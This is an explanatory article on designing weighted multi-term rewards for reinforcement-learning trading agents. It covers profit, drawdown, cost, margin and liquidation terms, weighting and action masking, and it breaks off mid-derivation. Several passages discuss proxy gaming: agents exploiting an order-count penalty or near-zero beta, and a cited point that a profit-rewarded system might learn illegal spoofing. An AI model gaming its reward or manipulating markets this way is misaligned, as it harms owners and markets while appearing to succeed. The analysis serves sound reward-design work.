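# Weighted multi-term rewards for trading agents: choosing the terms and weights, clipping the total, and checking for proxy gaming

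## What a trading agent is rewarded for, and why one number is not enough

A trading agent is a program that decides when to buy, sell or hold a financial asset. Reinforcement learning is one way to build such a program. The program trades in a simulated market and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for each decision. A learning algorithm, rather than the designer, determines the trading rules by searching for the behaviour that produces the highest total reward. The algorithm has no other information about what the agent's owner wants, so a flaw in the reward becomes a flaw in what the agent learns.

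Profit is the obvious thing to reward. Many recent designs subtract penalties from it for risk, heavy trading and breaking the account's rules, each multiplied by a weight that sets how much it counts.

### One trading step

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) describes a currency-trading simulator in which each step lasts one hour. At the close of the hour, the agent observes the last 24 hours of market data, ten numbers describing the account, and a list of the actions currently allowed. It then chooses an action, such as opening a position, adding to one, closing it or doing nothing. The simulator fills the order at the opening price of the next hour, so the agent can't trade at a price it has already seen. The simulator then deducts the trading costs,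 revalues the account at that hour's close and computes the reward. The cycle starts again with a new observation, and Saidd's training runs repeat it a million times.

What the agent learns is a policy, a rule for choosing an action from an observation. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

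Here $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Saidd sets it at 0.99, so a reward that arrives 100 hours after the next one counts for about 37% of its value. Because the sum includes future rewards, an agent can learn to accept a small loss now, such as the cost of opening a position, for a larger gain over the following day.

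### An account of USD 100,000

Saidd's simulated account starts with USD 100,000. Suppose the agent uses it to buy USD 1,000,000 worth of euros. Leverage is the size of the position divided by the value of the account, so here it is 10. The broker allows this because it holds part of the account as security, called the margin. If the maximum leverage is 30, the required margin is one thirtieth of the position, or USD 33,333.

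In the first hour the euro rises by 0.2%, a gain of USD 2,000. Opening the position cost USD 150 in all. That covers the spread (the gap between the buying and selling price), the broker's commission, and slippage, which is the difference between the expected price and the one the order received. Two more hours follow, one bad and one good:

| | Gain or loss after costs (USD) | Account value (USD) | Post-cost return | Drawdown |
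|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 100,000 | | 0% |
| Hour 1 | +1,850 | 101,850 | +1.85% | 0% |
| Hour 2 | −5,000 | 96,850 | −4.91% | 4.91% |
| Hour 3 | +2,000 | 98,850 | +2.07% | 2.95% |

Account value is cash plus the unrealised gain or loss on open positions. Post-cost return is the fractional change in account value over one step, after all costs, including any charge for financing a position overnight. Drawdown is the fall from the highest account value so far. Although the third hour is profitable, the account is still in drawdown because it has not regained its peak of USD 101,850. If the agent now sold the euros, it would have bought about a million dollars' worth and sold about the same amount. Its turnover, the amount traded divided by account value, would be about 20 over three hours.

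Leverage also brings the risk of forced liquidation, in which the broker closes the position without the trader's consent. Saidd's simulator does this when the account value falls below half of the required margin or below a fixed floor. Under the half-margin rule alone, and ignoring costs, the position above stays open until the euro has fallen by about 8.3%. At the full leverage of 30, a USD 3,000,000 position ties up the whole account as margin, and a 1.7% fall triggers liquidation.

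Regulators impose similar limits on real trading. ESMA (2018), the European Union's securities regulator, capped leverage at 30 to 1 on major currency pairs for retail customers trading contracts for differences, which pay out on a price change without the customer owning the asset. It also required providers to close positions at 50% of the minimum margin. National regulators later made these temporary measures permanent, according to the Maltese regulator MFSA's *Circular on ESMA Public Statement Identifying Derivatives within the Scope of CFDs* (2026). In Britain, a customer whose position had been closed argued that the 50% rule doesn't cover spread betting because it is gambling. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2025) answered that the rule applies to financial spread bets.

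### What profit alone leaves out

A reward based on profit can be very short. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading* (2025) defines it as the change in the value of the portfolio over the step, less transaction costs, and brings in an index of market turbulence to guard against crashes. Without that index, the formula has a simple property. Write $V_t$ for account value after costs and add up the changes over a whole run:

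$$(V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \dots + (V_T - V_{T-1}) = V_T - V_0$$

When the reward is the change in account value at each step, the undiscounted total depends only on the starting and ending values. Suppose two agents both turn USD 100,000 into USD 110,000. One account never drops below USD 99,000, while the other falls to USD 55,000 at full leverage, USD 5,000 from forced liquidation. Both agents receive the same undiscounted total. Discounting changes the totals a little because early gains count for more, but it doesn't penalize the depth of the fall. Most owners would prefer the first account, because the second agent survived the particular price history in the simulator and a slightly worse one would have ended the run.

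Profit is also a noisy sign of skill. *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun et al., 2026) trained a language model to pick stocks from daily market news, rewarding it only for how far its picks beat the market index over ten days, after costs. The training data were Chinese, and the test ran from July to October 2025 with five seeds. On Chinese stocks, the model returned 37.6%, against 32.6% before training. On American stocks, which were not in its training data, its return fell from 16.9% to 12.6%. The share of its written reasoning that a judge model marked as hallucinated rose from about 2% to 23% on the Chinese test. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model memorising stocks that had recently done well. The American result is only suggestive, because the test lasted four months and the untrained model's return there varied between runs by about as much as the drop. The rise in hallucinated reasoning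 is much harder to explain by chance, and a profit-only reward does not measure it.

It is less clear whether trading costs need their own penalty. A post-cost reward already includes them, so it should fall when an agent trades too much. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026), which trains an agent to earn returns that do not depend on the market's direction, justifies a separate penalty on the grounds that high turnover makes a strategy harder to carry out at scale. Another reason is that simulated costs may be too low, which makes some trades look worthwhile in training even though their expected gain does not cover their true cost.

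### From one measure to a weighted sum

The early response to risk was to keep a single measure but choose a better one. Moody and Saffell's *Reinforcement Learning for Trading* (1998) proposed training a trading agent directly on the financial measure its owner cares about, such as profit, wealth or the Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. It describes a whole record of trading, but a learning algorithm needs a score at every step. The paper therefore used the differential Sharpe ratio, which estimates how much the latest return raises or lowers a running Sharpe ratio.

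They tested the idea on monthly data, with an agent that took positions in the S&P 500 stock index or held Treasury bills and paid 0.5% for each trade. The test covered 1970 to 1994, and each year the agent retrained on only the previous 20 years. Thirty versions of their main system, voting together, reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.83, against 0.34 for buying and holding the index. A second system, using a different learning method, reached 0.63. It traded much more often, which Moody and Saffell thought might explain the gap. Neither system had separate penalty terms; the returns already included trading costs, and the ratio accounted for risk. Moody and Saffell (2001) published the approach in a journal article, *Learning to trade via direct reinforcement*, which later work on trading rewards often cites.

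Single measures were the norm for a long time. Saidd lists seven representative studies from 2001 to 2021 and classes the reward in each as a single scalar, usually profit or return. The Sharpe ratio is also incomplete, because it counts sudden gains as variation just like sudden losses and does not account for margin. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, argue that any single measure encourages the agent to raise that measure even if everything else gets worse, and they combine four measures of return and risk. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) also combines terms, subtracting a drawdown penalty from Moody and Saffell's differential Sharpe ratio.

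All these combined rewards are cases of one formula, which Saidd states in full:

$$R_t = \sum_i w_i\, c_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Each component $c_i$ is a number computed from the state before the step, the action, and the state after it. Each weight $w_i$ is fixed before training, and penalties are negative components. Suppose a reward has two components, the post-cost return with a weight of 1 and a penalty for the current drawdown with a weight of 0.5. In the third hour of the account above, the return adds 0.0207 and the drawdown subtracts 0.0147, so the reward is 0.006. If the drawdown weight were 1, the reward for the same profitable hour would be negative.

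Saidd's reward has eleven components, and he sorts them by function into four groups:

| Group | What it covers | Components in Saidd's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Gain or loss on the account | Post-cost profit |
| Risk | How uneven the path of the account is | Volatility, drawdown |
| Friction | The cost and the amount of trading | Transaction burden, overtrading |
| Constraint | Breaking account rules, or coming close | Margin use, forced liquidation, invalid actions |

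Three of the eleven fit the scheme loosely. One gives a small bonus for holding a position that stays profitable. The other two penalise adding to a winning position (pyramiding) and adding to a losing one (martingale trading).

Few designs use this many terms. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) has two, profit and a drawdown penalty. *AlphaZeroBeta* combines risk-adjusted return with penalties for correlation with the market and for turnover. *PPO-HRAP* (2026) subtracts penalties from return for new drawdown, turnover, and departing from the allocation that preset rules assign to current market conditions. An owner might want low drawdown for its own sake, but the allocation penalty reflects the designer's theory of how to get good results. If that theory is wrong, the reward penalizes the agent for choosing a better allocation.

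### The reward as a stand-in

The learner receives one number per step, however many components the reward has. Saidd's simulator records all eleven components for later inspection but gives the learner only their total, clipped to limit extreme values. The learner cannot tell from the total alone whether an hour was quiet with a small gain or volatile with a large penalty that offset most of a large gain.

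A trading agent maximises a proxy reward, a number that stands in for the intended objective. The intended objective is what the owner wants, including things that no component of the reward measures. The two can differ on legality. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) points out that a system rewarded for making money on the stock market might earn most by illegal manipulation, such as spoofing, which means moving the price by placing orders it plans to cancel. An owner who wants lawful profit has to include legality in the reward or prevent manipulation some other way.

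Proxy gaming means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended objective, or that harm it. Suppose an owner wants to spend less on trading and adds a penalty for every order. An agent that used to build up a USD 1,000,000 position through ten orders over a day can instead place a single order in the first hour. The penalty falls by nine tenths, which raises the reward, but the commission stays the same because it depends on the amount traded. The owner saves nothing, and the account holds the full position, bought at a single price, for the rest of the day.

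The agent in this example is working correctly, since it found a policy that scores higher under the reward it was given. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) calls this behavior proxy gaming, while much of the literature calls it reward hacking or specification gaming. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which compares the proxy with a true reward.

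The training reward is a poor measure of success because it is a proxy that can rise while the owner gains nothing. Evaluation needs separate metrics computed from the account record, such as cumulative return, Sharpe ratio, maximum drawdown, turnover, and the number of forced liquidations. Reward totals also cannot be compared between two reward designs, since doubling the weight on a penalty lowers the total even if the agent behaves the same way.

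Separate metrics can also rank agents differently. Saidd trained one agent with a menu of ten actions and another with three, under matched settings. The ten-action agent returned 57.1%, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.77 and a maximum drawdown of 2.3%. The three-action agent returned 33.2%, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.43 and a maximum drawdown of 0.3%. Both results come from a single seed and from the same data the agents trained on, so they give no estimate of future profit. Even if these results were reliable, which agent is better would depend on how much return the owner would give up for steadier returns, and the designer has to decide that before training, when setting the weights.

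## Defining the return, risk, friction and constraint terms

A weight has no meaning until the designer has defined the number it multiplies. Even a plain instruction such as "penalise drawdown" can become at least three different formulas, and each one favours different behaviour. Saidd's reward has enough components to show most of the choices involved:

| Component | Weight | When it applies | Behaviour it should produce |
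|---|---|---|---|
| Post-cost profit | 1.00 | Every step | Make money after costs |
| Holding incentive | 0.03 | An open position stays profitable and drawdown is contained | Keep winning positions open |
| Volatility | 0.01 | Every step, in proportion to recent swings in account value | Keep the account steady |
| Drawdown | 0.05 | Drawdown increases; stronger beyond a severe threshold | Avoid deep falls |
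| Transaction burden | 0.10 | The account pays spread, slippage, commission or overnight financing | Avoid costly churning |
| Overtrading | 0.02 | Recent trades are unusually frequent, up to a cap | Leave positions alone |
| Pyramiding | 0.05 | The agent adds to a winning position; grows with each addition | Limit bets on a winning streak |
| Martingale | 0.12 | The agent adds to a losing position; grows with each addition | Avoid doubling down |
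| Margin use | 0.05 | Margin in use passes a cautious threshold | Back away from the leverage limit |
| Forced liquidation | 2.00 | The broker closes the position | Never let this happen |
| Constraint violation | 0.10 | The agent attempts an invalid action | Propose only legal trades |

Saidd describes these triggers in words, without closed formulas, so anyone rebuilding the reward would have to fill in details such as how many hours to measure volatility over. The weights can't be compared directly because the components have very different scales.

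### Return terms

Saidd's profit component is the post-cost return for the hour:

$$c_{\text{profit}} = \frac{V_{t+1} - V_t}{V_t}$$

This formula values open positions at current prices, which is called marking to market. The alternative is to count only realised profit, which is the profit from positions the agent has closed.

Rewarding only realised profit gives the agent a reason to postpone losses. In the second hour of the example account, the euro position lost USD 5,000. A marked-to-market reward falls immediately, but under a realised-profit reward the agent could keep the position open and receive zero each hour until it sold. Because discounting makes later rewards count for less, the agent would tend to sell winners early and keep losers, even when it had no forecast of prices.

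Bertašius (2025), in *The use of Reinforcement Learning in Algorithmic Trading*, also marks positions to market, using the price midway between the buying and selling prices. An agent that buys euros in his simulator loses half the spread immediately and the other half when it sells. He tests three versions of profit: the change in money, the percentage change, and the change in the logarithm of account value. If an account of USD 100,000 gains 10% and then loses 10%, it ends at USD 99,000. The percentage returns add up to zero, while the other two versions show a loss. *PPO-HRAP* uses the logarithm. The choice between percentage and logarithm matters little for small hourly moves, since the two differ by roughly half the square of the return.

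Some designers bend the profit term so that large changes count differently. Lazov (2023), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Trader without Offline Training*, rewards a cryptocurrency trader with

$$r = x - \left(\frac{x}{2}\right)^2$$

where $x$ is the change in marked-to-market wealth. Lazov added the squared part to discourage risky trades, but it applies to gains as well as losses. The reward peaks at a gain of 2 units of money, falls back to zero at 4 and is negative beyond that. An agent holding coins worth 100 units reaches zero reward when the price rises by 4%, and any larger gain counts as a loss.

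The differential Sharpe ratio has a similar shape, but its peak is much further away. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* calculates it as $z - \tfrac{1}{2} S z^2$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the latest return exceeds its running average and $S$ is the running Sharpe ratio. The peak is at $z = 1/S$. With a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.06, or about 1 annualized, the peak is about 17 standard deviations above average, so the agent will almost never reach it.

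Saidd's holding incentive is also a return term, but it rewards staying in a profitable position rather than the profit itself. Profit already rises while the position keeps gaining, so the bonus gives the agent a reason to stay in after it has stopped expecting further gains. Saidd does not say whether the bonus depends on position size. If it doesn't, a tiny profitable position earns the same bonus as a large one.

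### Volatility and drawdown

A volatility penalty usually subtracts the standard deviation of recent returns, so a single bad hour affects the reward until it leaves the window. With a 24-hour window, it raises the penalty for most of the following day, even if the agent sold everything right after the loss. A sudden gain has the same effect. Bertašius tests several other risk adjustments, including a penalty on conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. That measure ignores sudden gains, but it depends on very few observations. For example, it uses only five returns if the window holds 100 and the cutoff is the worst 5%.

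The designer has more options for the drawdown term. If $D_t$ is the drawdown at step $t$, the penalty can depend on the level $D_t$, on increases only, $\max(D_t - D_{t-1},\, 0)$, or on the signed change $D_t - D_{t-1}$, which adds to the reward when the account recovers. The table applies all three to the example account, with a fourth hour added in which the account regains its peak. Figures are in percentage points, before weighting.

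| Penalty | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0 | 4.91 | 2.95 | 0 | 7.86 |
| Increase only | 0 | 4.91 | 0 | 0 | 4.91 |
| Signed change | 0 | 4.91 | −1.96 | −2.95 | 0 |

With the level form, the total penalty depends on how far the account falls below its peak and how long it stays there. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* squares the drawdown, so the penalty per step is four times as large at 20% as at 10%. After a loss, an agent that moves entirely into cash stays in drawdown and receives the same penalty at every step. The penalty stops only when the agent recovers the loss, which may require taking more risk. *PPO-HRAP* avoids the level form because it would keep penalising the agent for past market stress.

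*PPO-HRAP* penalises only increases in drawdown, and Saidd's "incremental" penalty appears to do the same. An agent whose account is 20% below its peak therefore receives no further penalty unless the account falls again. A fall after a partial recovery is penalised even if the account sets no new low. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* squares the increase, so it penalises a slow decline less than a sudden one of the same size. A fall of 10 percentage points in one step adds a penalty of 0.01 before weighting, while ten falls of 1 point add 0.001 in total.

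*PPO-HRAP* also scales the drawdown penalty with the VIX, an index of expected volatility in the American stock market. The multiplier is 0.05 in normal conditions. It doubles when the VIX is two standard deviations above its average for the past year and drops to zero when the VIX is two standard deviations below, so the agent receives no drawdown penalty in a very calm market.

The signed change looks like a reasonable compromise, but it deters very little. Without discounting, everything cancels except the drawdown at the end of the run. With discounting, a little algebra gives

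$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (D_{t+1} - D_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D_{t+1} - D_0$$

The agent cannot control the starting drawdown $D_0$, so the part of the signed-change penalty it can affect equals a level penalty multiplied by $1-\gamma$. With a discount factor of 0.99, replacing a level penalty with a signed-change penalty of the same weight therefore reduces the penalty to a hundredth of its strength.

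If the formula used $\gamma D_{t+1} - D_t$ instead, even that remainder would vanish. This form is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 does not change which policy is best. Saidd cites their result and notes that penalties for drawdown, overtrading and margin use generally lack this form. These penalties are included because they can change the best policy, but for the same reason a badly defined penalty can make a worse policy optimal under the reward.

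### The Srivastava reward and near-zero beta

Srivastava and colleagues use four terms, each calculated over a record of $T$ trading days:

$$\mathcal{R} = w_1 R_{\text{ann}} - w_2\, \sigma_{\text{down}} + w_3 D_{\text{ret}} + w_4 T_{\text{ry}}$$

| Term | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised return | $R_{\text{ann}} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1+R_{p,t})\right)^{252/T} - 1$ | Growth of the account, scaled to a year of 252 trading days |
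| Downside risk | $\sigma_{\text{down}} = \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \min(R_{p,t},\, 0)^2\right)^{1/2}$ | Size of the losses, ignoring gains |
| Differential return | $D_{\text{ret}} = (\mu_p - \mu_b)/\beta$ | Average daily return above a benchmark, divided by beta |
| Treynor ratio | $T_{\text{ry}} = (R_{\text{ann}} - R_f)/\beta$ | Annual return above the risk-free rate, divided by beta |

Here $R_{p,t}$ is the portfolio's return on day $t$, $\mu_p$ and $\mu_b$ are the average daily returns of the portfolio and the benchmark, and $R_f$ is the risk-free rate. Beta measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. It is the covariance of their returns divided by the variance of the market's return. A portfolio with a beta of 0.5 tends to rise 0.5% when the market rises 1%.

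Three of the four terms rise with the portfolio's return when beta is positive, so return enters the reward three times. If beta is 1 and the risk-free rate is zero, the Treynor ratio equals the annualised return, and $w_1$ and $w_4$ weight the same quantity.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that every term is bounded, and they rely on this for numerical stability and for their claim that training converges. Two of the terms divide by beta, so they are bounded only if beta stays away from zero. The paper assumes that beta lies between 0.3 and 3 and that annual returns never exceed 300%. Even then, it derives a limit of 2,520 for the Treynor ratio, partly because it mistakenly multiplies an annual return by 252 to annualise it again. Without this error, the limit would be 10.

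The beta in these formulas is the portfolio's, which depends on the positions the agent chooses, so it can fall outside the range of 0.3 to 3 that is plausible for a single stock. Srivastava and colleagues let their agent take long, short or neutral positions (a short position gains when the price falls). If an agent puts a tenth of its account into a stock with a beta of 1 and keeps the rest in cash, its portfolio has a beta of 0.1. If it holds only cash, beta is zero and neither ratio is defined.

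Agents can also learn to keep beta near zero when their reward favours it. *AlphaZeroBeta* requires the agent's long and short positions to be equal in value, and its reward penalises correlation with the market. In tests on seven stock indices between 2014 and 2024, the agent kept that correlation close to zero. Beta is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the portfolio's volatility to the market's, so beta was also close to zero.

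Suppose, for example, that the market, which is also the benchmark, gains 10% in a year. The risk-free rate is 4%, and the simulator pays no interest on cash. The agent holds a constant share of its account in a market index fund. The figures ignore trading costs and compounding, and the differential return is multiplied by 252 to make the last two columns comparable.

| Position in the index | Beta | Account's return | Treynor ratio | Differential return, annualised |
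|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% long | 1 | +10% | 0.06 | 0 |
| 30% long | 0.3 | +3% | −0.03 | −2.3 × 0.1 = −0.23 |
| 1% long | 0.01 | +0.1% | −3.9 | −9.9 |
| 1% short | −0.01 | −0.1% | +4.1 | +10.1 |

The account with the small short position lost money in a year when the market gained 10%, yet it scores highest on both ratios. Both numerators are negative, so dividing by a negative beta gives positive ratios. Cutting the short position to 0.1% multiplies both scores by about ten, and they keep growing without limit as the position shrinks toward zero. The boundedness claim therefore fails for any agent that can bring its beta close to zero. The paper's claim that the reward always increases with return also fails, because extra profit lowers both ratios when beta is negative.

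Srivastava and colleagues do not report an agent that exploited this, and one trained on a single volatile stock might never find it. A designer can still fix the problem easily. One option is to raise any beta below 0.3 to 0.3 before dividing. Another is to use Jensen's alpha, which avoids division by subtracting from the portfolio's return the return its beta would predict, $R_f + \beta(R_m - R_f)$, where $R_m$ is the market's return. Jensen's alpha is zero for the index position and about −4% for the 1% short position.

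### Charging for costs once or twice

Saidd's profit component is already net of trading costs, and the transaction-burden component subtracts them again. He calls this penalty "cost-normalized" but doesn't say what he divides the cost by. If he divides by account value, the double counting has a small effect. Opening the USD 1,000,000 position cost USD 150, which lowers the profit component by 0.0015. With a weight of 0.10, the penalty subtracts another 0.00015. The agent therefore learns as if the trade had cost USD 165, and would turn down a trade with an expected gain of USD 160 before costs, even though that trade is profitable on average. If he divides by something smaller, such as the cost of a typical trade, the second deduction could be many times larger than the first.

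*PPO-HRAP* charges for trading twice. Its simulator deducts 0.1% of the amount traded, and its reward subtracts another 0.15% as a turnover penalty. An agent moving from cash to a fully invested position therefore needs an expected gain of 0.25% to justify the trade, two and a half times the actual cost. Bertašius's four-term reward also includes a separate cost term. It is unclear whether this charges twice, because he describes a simulator with a commission and a spread but later lists transaction costs among the things his study excludes.

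*GIFT* (2026), a method that uses a language model to help design the inputs and rewards of a portfolio agent, starts from a base reward that charges once:

$$r_t = a_t^{\top} y_t - c\,\lVert a_t - a_{t-1} \rVert_1$$

The first part multiplies each asset's share of the account, $a_t$, by that asset's return, $y_t$, to give the portfolio's return before costs. The second part adds up the sizes of the changes in those shares and multiplies the sum by the cost rate $c$. The shares include cash, so moving 10% of the account from cash into a stock changes two shares by 10 percentage points each. Read literally, the formula then applies the cost rate to 20% of the account, although the agent traded only 10%. Switching 10% from one stock to another also gives 20%, but that figure is correct because the agent sells 10% and buys 10%.

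Charging twice is sometimes reasonable. If the second charge is a tenth of the first, the designer is in effect assuming that true costs are 10% higher than simulated ones. But a designer who believes this can raise the costs in the simulator instead, so that the account record and every metric calculated from it include them. A separate penalty makes more sense when trading has a drawback that never reaches the account, such as the time staff spend checking orders.

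Saidd's overtrading penalty depends on how often the agent trades, so it discourages frequent small trades, which may each cost little. The penalty is capped, and once an agent reaches the cap, only the cost-based terms discourage further trading. Srivastava and colleagues don't include a friction penalty in their reward. Their simulator charges 0.1% per trade, which lowers the portfolio's returns and therefore the reward.

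### Pyramiding and martingale scaling

Two of Saidd's penalties apply when the agent adds to an open position. One is for pyramiding, which means adding after the price has moved in the agent's favour, and the other is for martingale scaling, which means adding after the price has moved against the agent. The name "martingale" comes from a betting system in which a gambler doubles the stake after every loss so that one win recovers all the earlier losses.

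Take the account of USD 100,000 with USD 1,000,000 in euros. Suppose the agent buys another USD 1,000,000 worth after the price has moved by 2%. Ignoring costs:

| | Pyramiding, after a 2% rise | Martingale, after a 2% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Account value | USD 120,000 | USD 80,000 |
| Position value | USD 2,020,000 | USD 1,980,000 |
| Leverage | 16.8 | 24.8 |
| Price change that brings the trade back to zero profit | 1% fall | 1% rise |
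| Further fall that triggers forced liquidation | 4.3% | 2.4% |

Martingale scaling halves the price rise needed to break even, which would be about 2% without the second purchase. Small recoveries are common, so the method often works, and a profit-based reward will reinforce it each time it does. The danger is that a smaller further fall in price can now take the account to the simulator's floor of USD 25,000. As the last row shows, a fall of 2.4% is enough after the agent doubles the losing position, compared with 5.6% if it had left the position alone.

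Pyramiding also raises leverage, but from a larger account. That difference supports Saidd's decision to weight the martingale penalty 2.4 times as heavily as the pyramiding penalty, though the exact ratio is his judgement. Both penalties grow with the number of additions, which the simulator separately caps.

### Smooth penalties and event flags

Saidd's margin-use and liquidation penalties deal with the same danger at different stages. The margin penalty increases smoothly once the agent's margin use passes a threshold. The liquidation penalty is an event flag, which stays at zero until a liquidation occurs.

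A flag matches the rule exactly, but the agent learns slowly from it because it provides no signal until a liquidation occurs. The learning algorithm then has to work out which of many earlier decisions caused the liquidation. A smooth penalty provides feedback at every step, but it also lowers the reward of an agent that has broken no rule. An owner who is comfortable with leverage of 20 would not want a penalty that starts at 10. Using both, as Saidd does, gives the agent an early warning and keeps a large penalty for liquidation itself. The liquidation penalty is added to the trading loss, which marking to market has already counted, although clipping limits how much of the penalty reaches the learner.

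Lazov uses a flag for failed trades. When the agent tries to buy or sell without enough money or coins, the simulator rejects the order and subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The smallest trade is 10 units, so the deduction equals 1% of that. He suggests the same deduction in live trading for orders the agent cancels because they did not fill in time.

With any penalty of this kind, an agent will break the rule whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty takes away. *VAM* (2026), a study of language models that play chess, formalises this. A finite penalty discourages forbidden moves but still gives them a value, and the best policy stops choosing them entirely only as the penalty grows towards infinity. At that limit, the penalty has the same effect as removing the forbidden moves from the available options.

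### Action masking

Action masking prevents an agent from choosing illegal actions. At every step, Saidd's simulator calculates which of the agent's ten actions are legal. The agent can't open a new position when it already has one, add to a position beyond the cap, or place an order without enough free margin. Doing nothing is always legal. The agent takes the legal action with the highest estimated value, except when it explores by picking a legal action at random.

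The mask also has to apply during learning. Saidd's algorithm estimates the value of a decision by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action. The agent never takes illegal actions, so its value estimates for them may be badly wrong. If the algorithm could choose an illegal action as the best one, those errors would spread to the values of legal actions. Saidd therefore stores the mask with each recorded step and considers only legal next actions.

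With masking, the constraint-violation penalty rarely applies. The simulator replaces any illegal order with "do nothing" and raises the violation flag, but a masked agent never sends such an order. The flag can go up only if a second check, on margin and leverage just before the trade, rejects an order that the mask allowed. The penalty is therefore zero at nearly every step, and its weight of 0.10 could be ten times larger without much effect.

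*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020), which Saidd cites in support of masking, compared it with penalties in a strategy game. On a 4-by-4 map, agents that lost 1 point for each invalid action finished with an average score of 0, while masked agents reached 40. The result shows how a penalty can fail during training, because an agent that mostly collects penalties may never discover what earns a reward. However, a strategy game is very different from a currency market, and a smaller penalty might have done better.

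*PPO-HRAP* changes the agent's actions differently, by blending them with a preset target, and this also weakens one of its own penalties. A rule sets the target position from market trends and the VIX, and the simulator takes a position that is 40% the agent's choice and 60% the target. The reward then subtracts a penalty based on the squared distance between the actual position and the target. Blending cuts that distance to 40% of what it would otherwise be, so the penalty is only 16% as large.

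Masking works only for rules that the simulator can check before a trade. It can block an order that needs too much margin, but it can't rule out a liquidation, because that depends on prices after the order. An agent trained with a mask also doesn't learn to avoid illegal actions, so the live trading system needs the same mask, updated whenever the broker's rules change.

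## Working out what the weights tell the agent to do

### Weights as exchange rates

Simple arithmetic can show much of what a weighted reward encourages before training. Because the reward is a sum, more of one component can make up for less of another, at a rate set by the weights. If profit has weight $w_1$ and a penalty has weight $w_2$, one unit of the penalty cancels $w_2/w_1$ units of profit.

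Saidd gives profit, a fractional return, a weight of 1.00 and constraint violations a weight of 0.10. If the violation flag equals 1, one invalid order therefore cancels a return of 0.10, the same as losing 10% of the account. The 10% figure is conditional on that value of the flag. It also depends on the unit of profit, as the table shows for an account of USD 100,000 and a weight of 0.10 throughout:

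| Unit of the profit component | Profit that cancels one violation | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the account | 0.10 | USD 10,000 |
| Percent of the account | 0.10% | USD 100 |
| US dollars | 0.10 | USD 0.10 |

The typical size of a component matters as much as its unit. Suppose the volatility component is the standard deviation of the account's hourly returns, which is 0.05%. With Saidd's weight of 0.01, the penalty is 0.000005 an hour, or 50 cents on USD 100,000. The violation weight is ten times the volatility weight, but the penalty for a violation is 20,000 times the hourly volatility penalty.

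Only the ratios between weights affect which policy is best. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number can still affect how well the algorithm learns and how often clipping applies.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) converts the weights in published self-driving rewards into a quantity that people can judge. For each reward, it estimates the distance per collision at which driving scores the same as safely refusing to move. It plots these distances beside estimates for real American drivers, including a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The real drivers are at the safer end of the chart. Under the rewards at the other end, a car could crash more often than the drunk teenager and still score better by driving than by staying parked.

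The same conversion works for forced liquidation, which has a weight of 2.00 in Saidd's reward. If a liquidation sets the flag to 1, it cancels returns totaling 200%, ignoring discounting and clipping. Spread over the 20,000 hours of his training data, that is 0.01% an hour. A reckless agent that was liquidated once in three years would match a careful one if it earned USD 10 an hour more on USD 100,000, after counting the liquidation loss. An owner can judge whether that is acceptable much more easily than whether 2.00 is the right weight.

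Some designers rescale the components automatically. QuantRL-Lab's *Reward Shaping for Financial Agents*, a guide to a trading library, recommends a setting that uses running statistics to give every component a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each weight then applies to one standard deviation of its component instead of one unit. But the agent's behaviour changes the standard deviation. A violation flag raised once in 10,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 0.01, and one raised once in 100 steps has a standard deviation of about 0.1. With a weight of 0.10 and the hourly returns above, a violation lowers the reward as much as a 0.5% loss in the first case and a 0.05% loss in the second, so the penalty per violation shrinks as violations become more frequent. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels any multiplier inside a component, so the turnover penalty factor of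 0.001 in the guide's example has no effect.

### A one-step model of position size

Exchange rates give the price of an event, but a designer also needs to know how large a position the weights encourage. A model with a single step answers this. Let $x$ be the position as a multiple of the account, so $x = 1$ means fully invested, and let $x_0$ be the position before trading. The expected reward is

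$$x\mu - \lambda x^2\sigma^2 - (c+k)\,|x - x_0|$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the asset's return over the step, and $\lambda$ is the weight on risk. The true cost per unit traded is $c$, and $k$ is an added turnover penalty. This example uses $\mu = 0.0005$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, plausible daily figures for a stock index, and $\lambda = 2$.

Without costs, increasing the position slightly changes the reward at a rate of $\mu - 2\lambda\sigma^2 x$. The best position is where this rate reaches zero:

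$$x^* = \frac{\mu}{2\lambda\sigma^2} = \frac{0.0005}{0.0004} = 1.25$$

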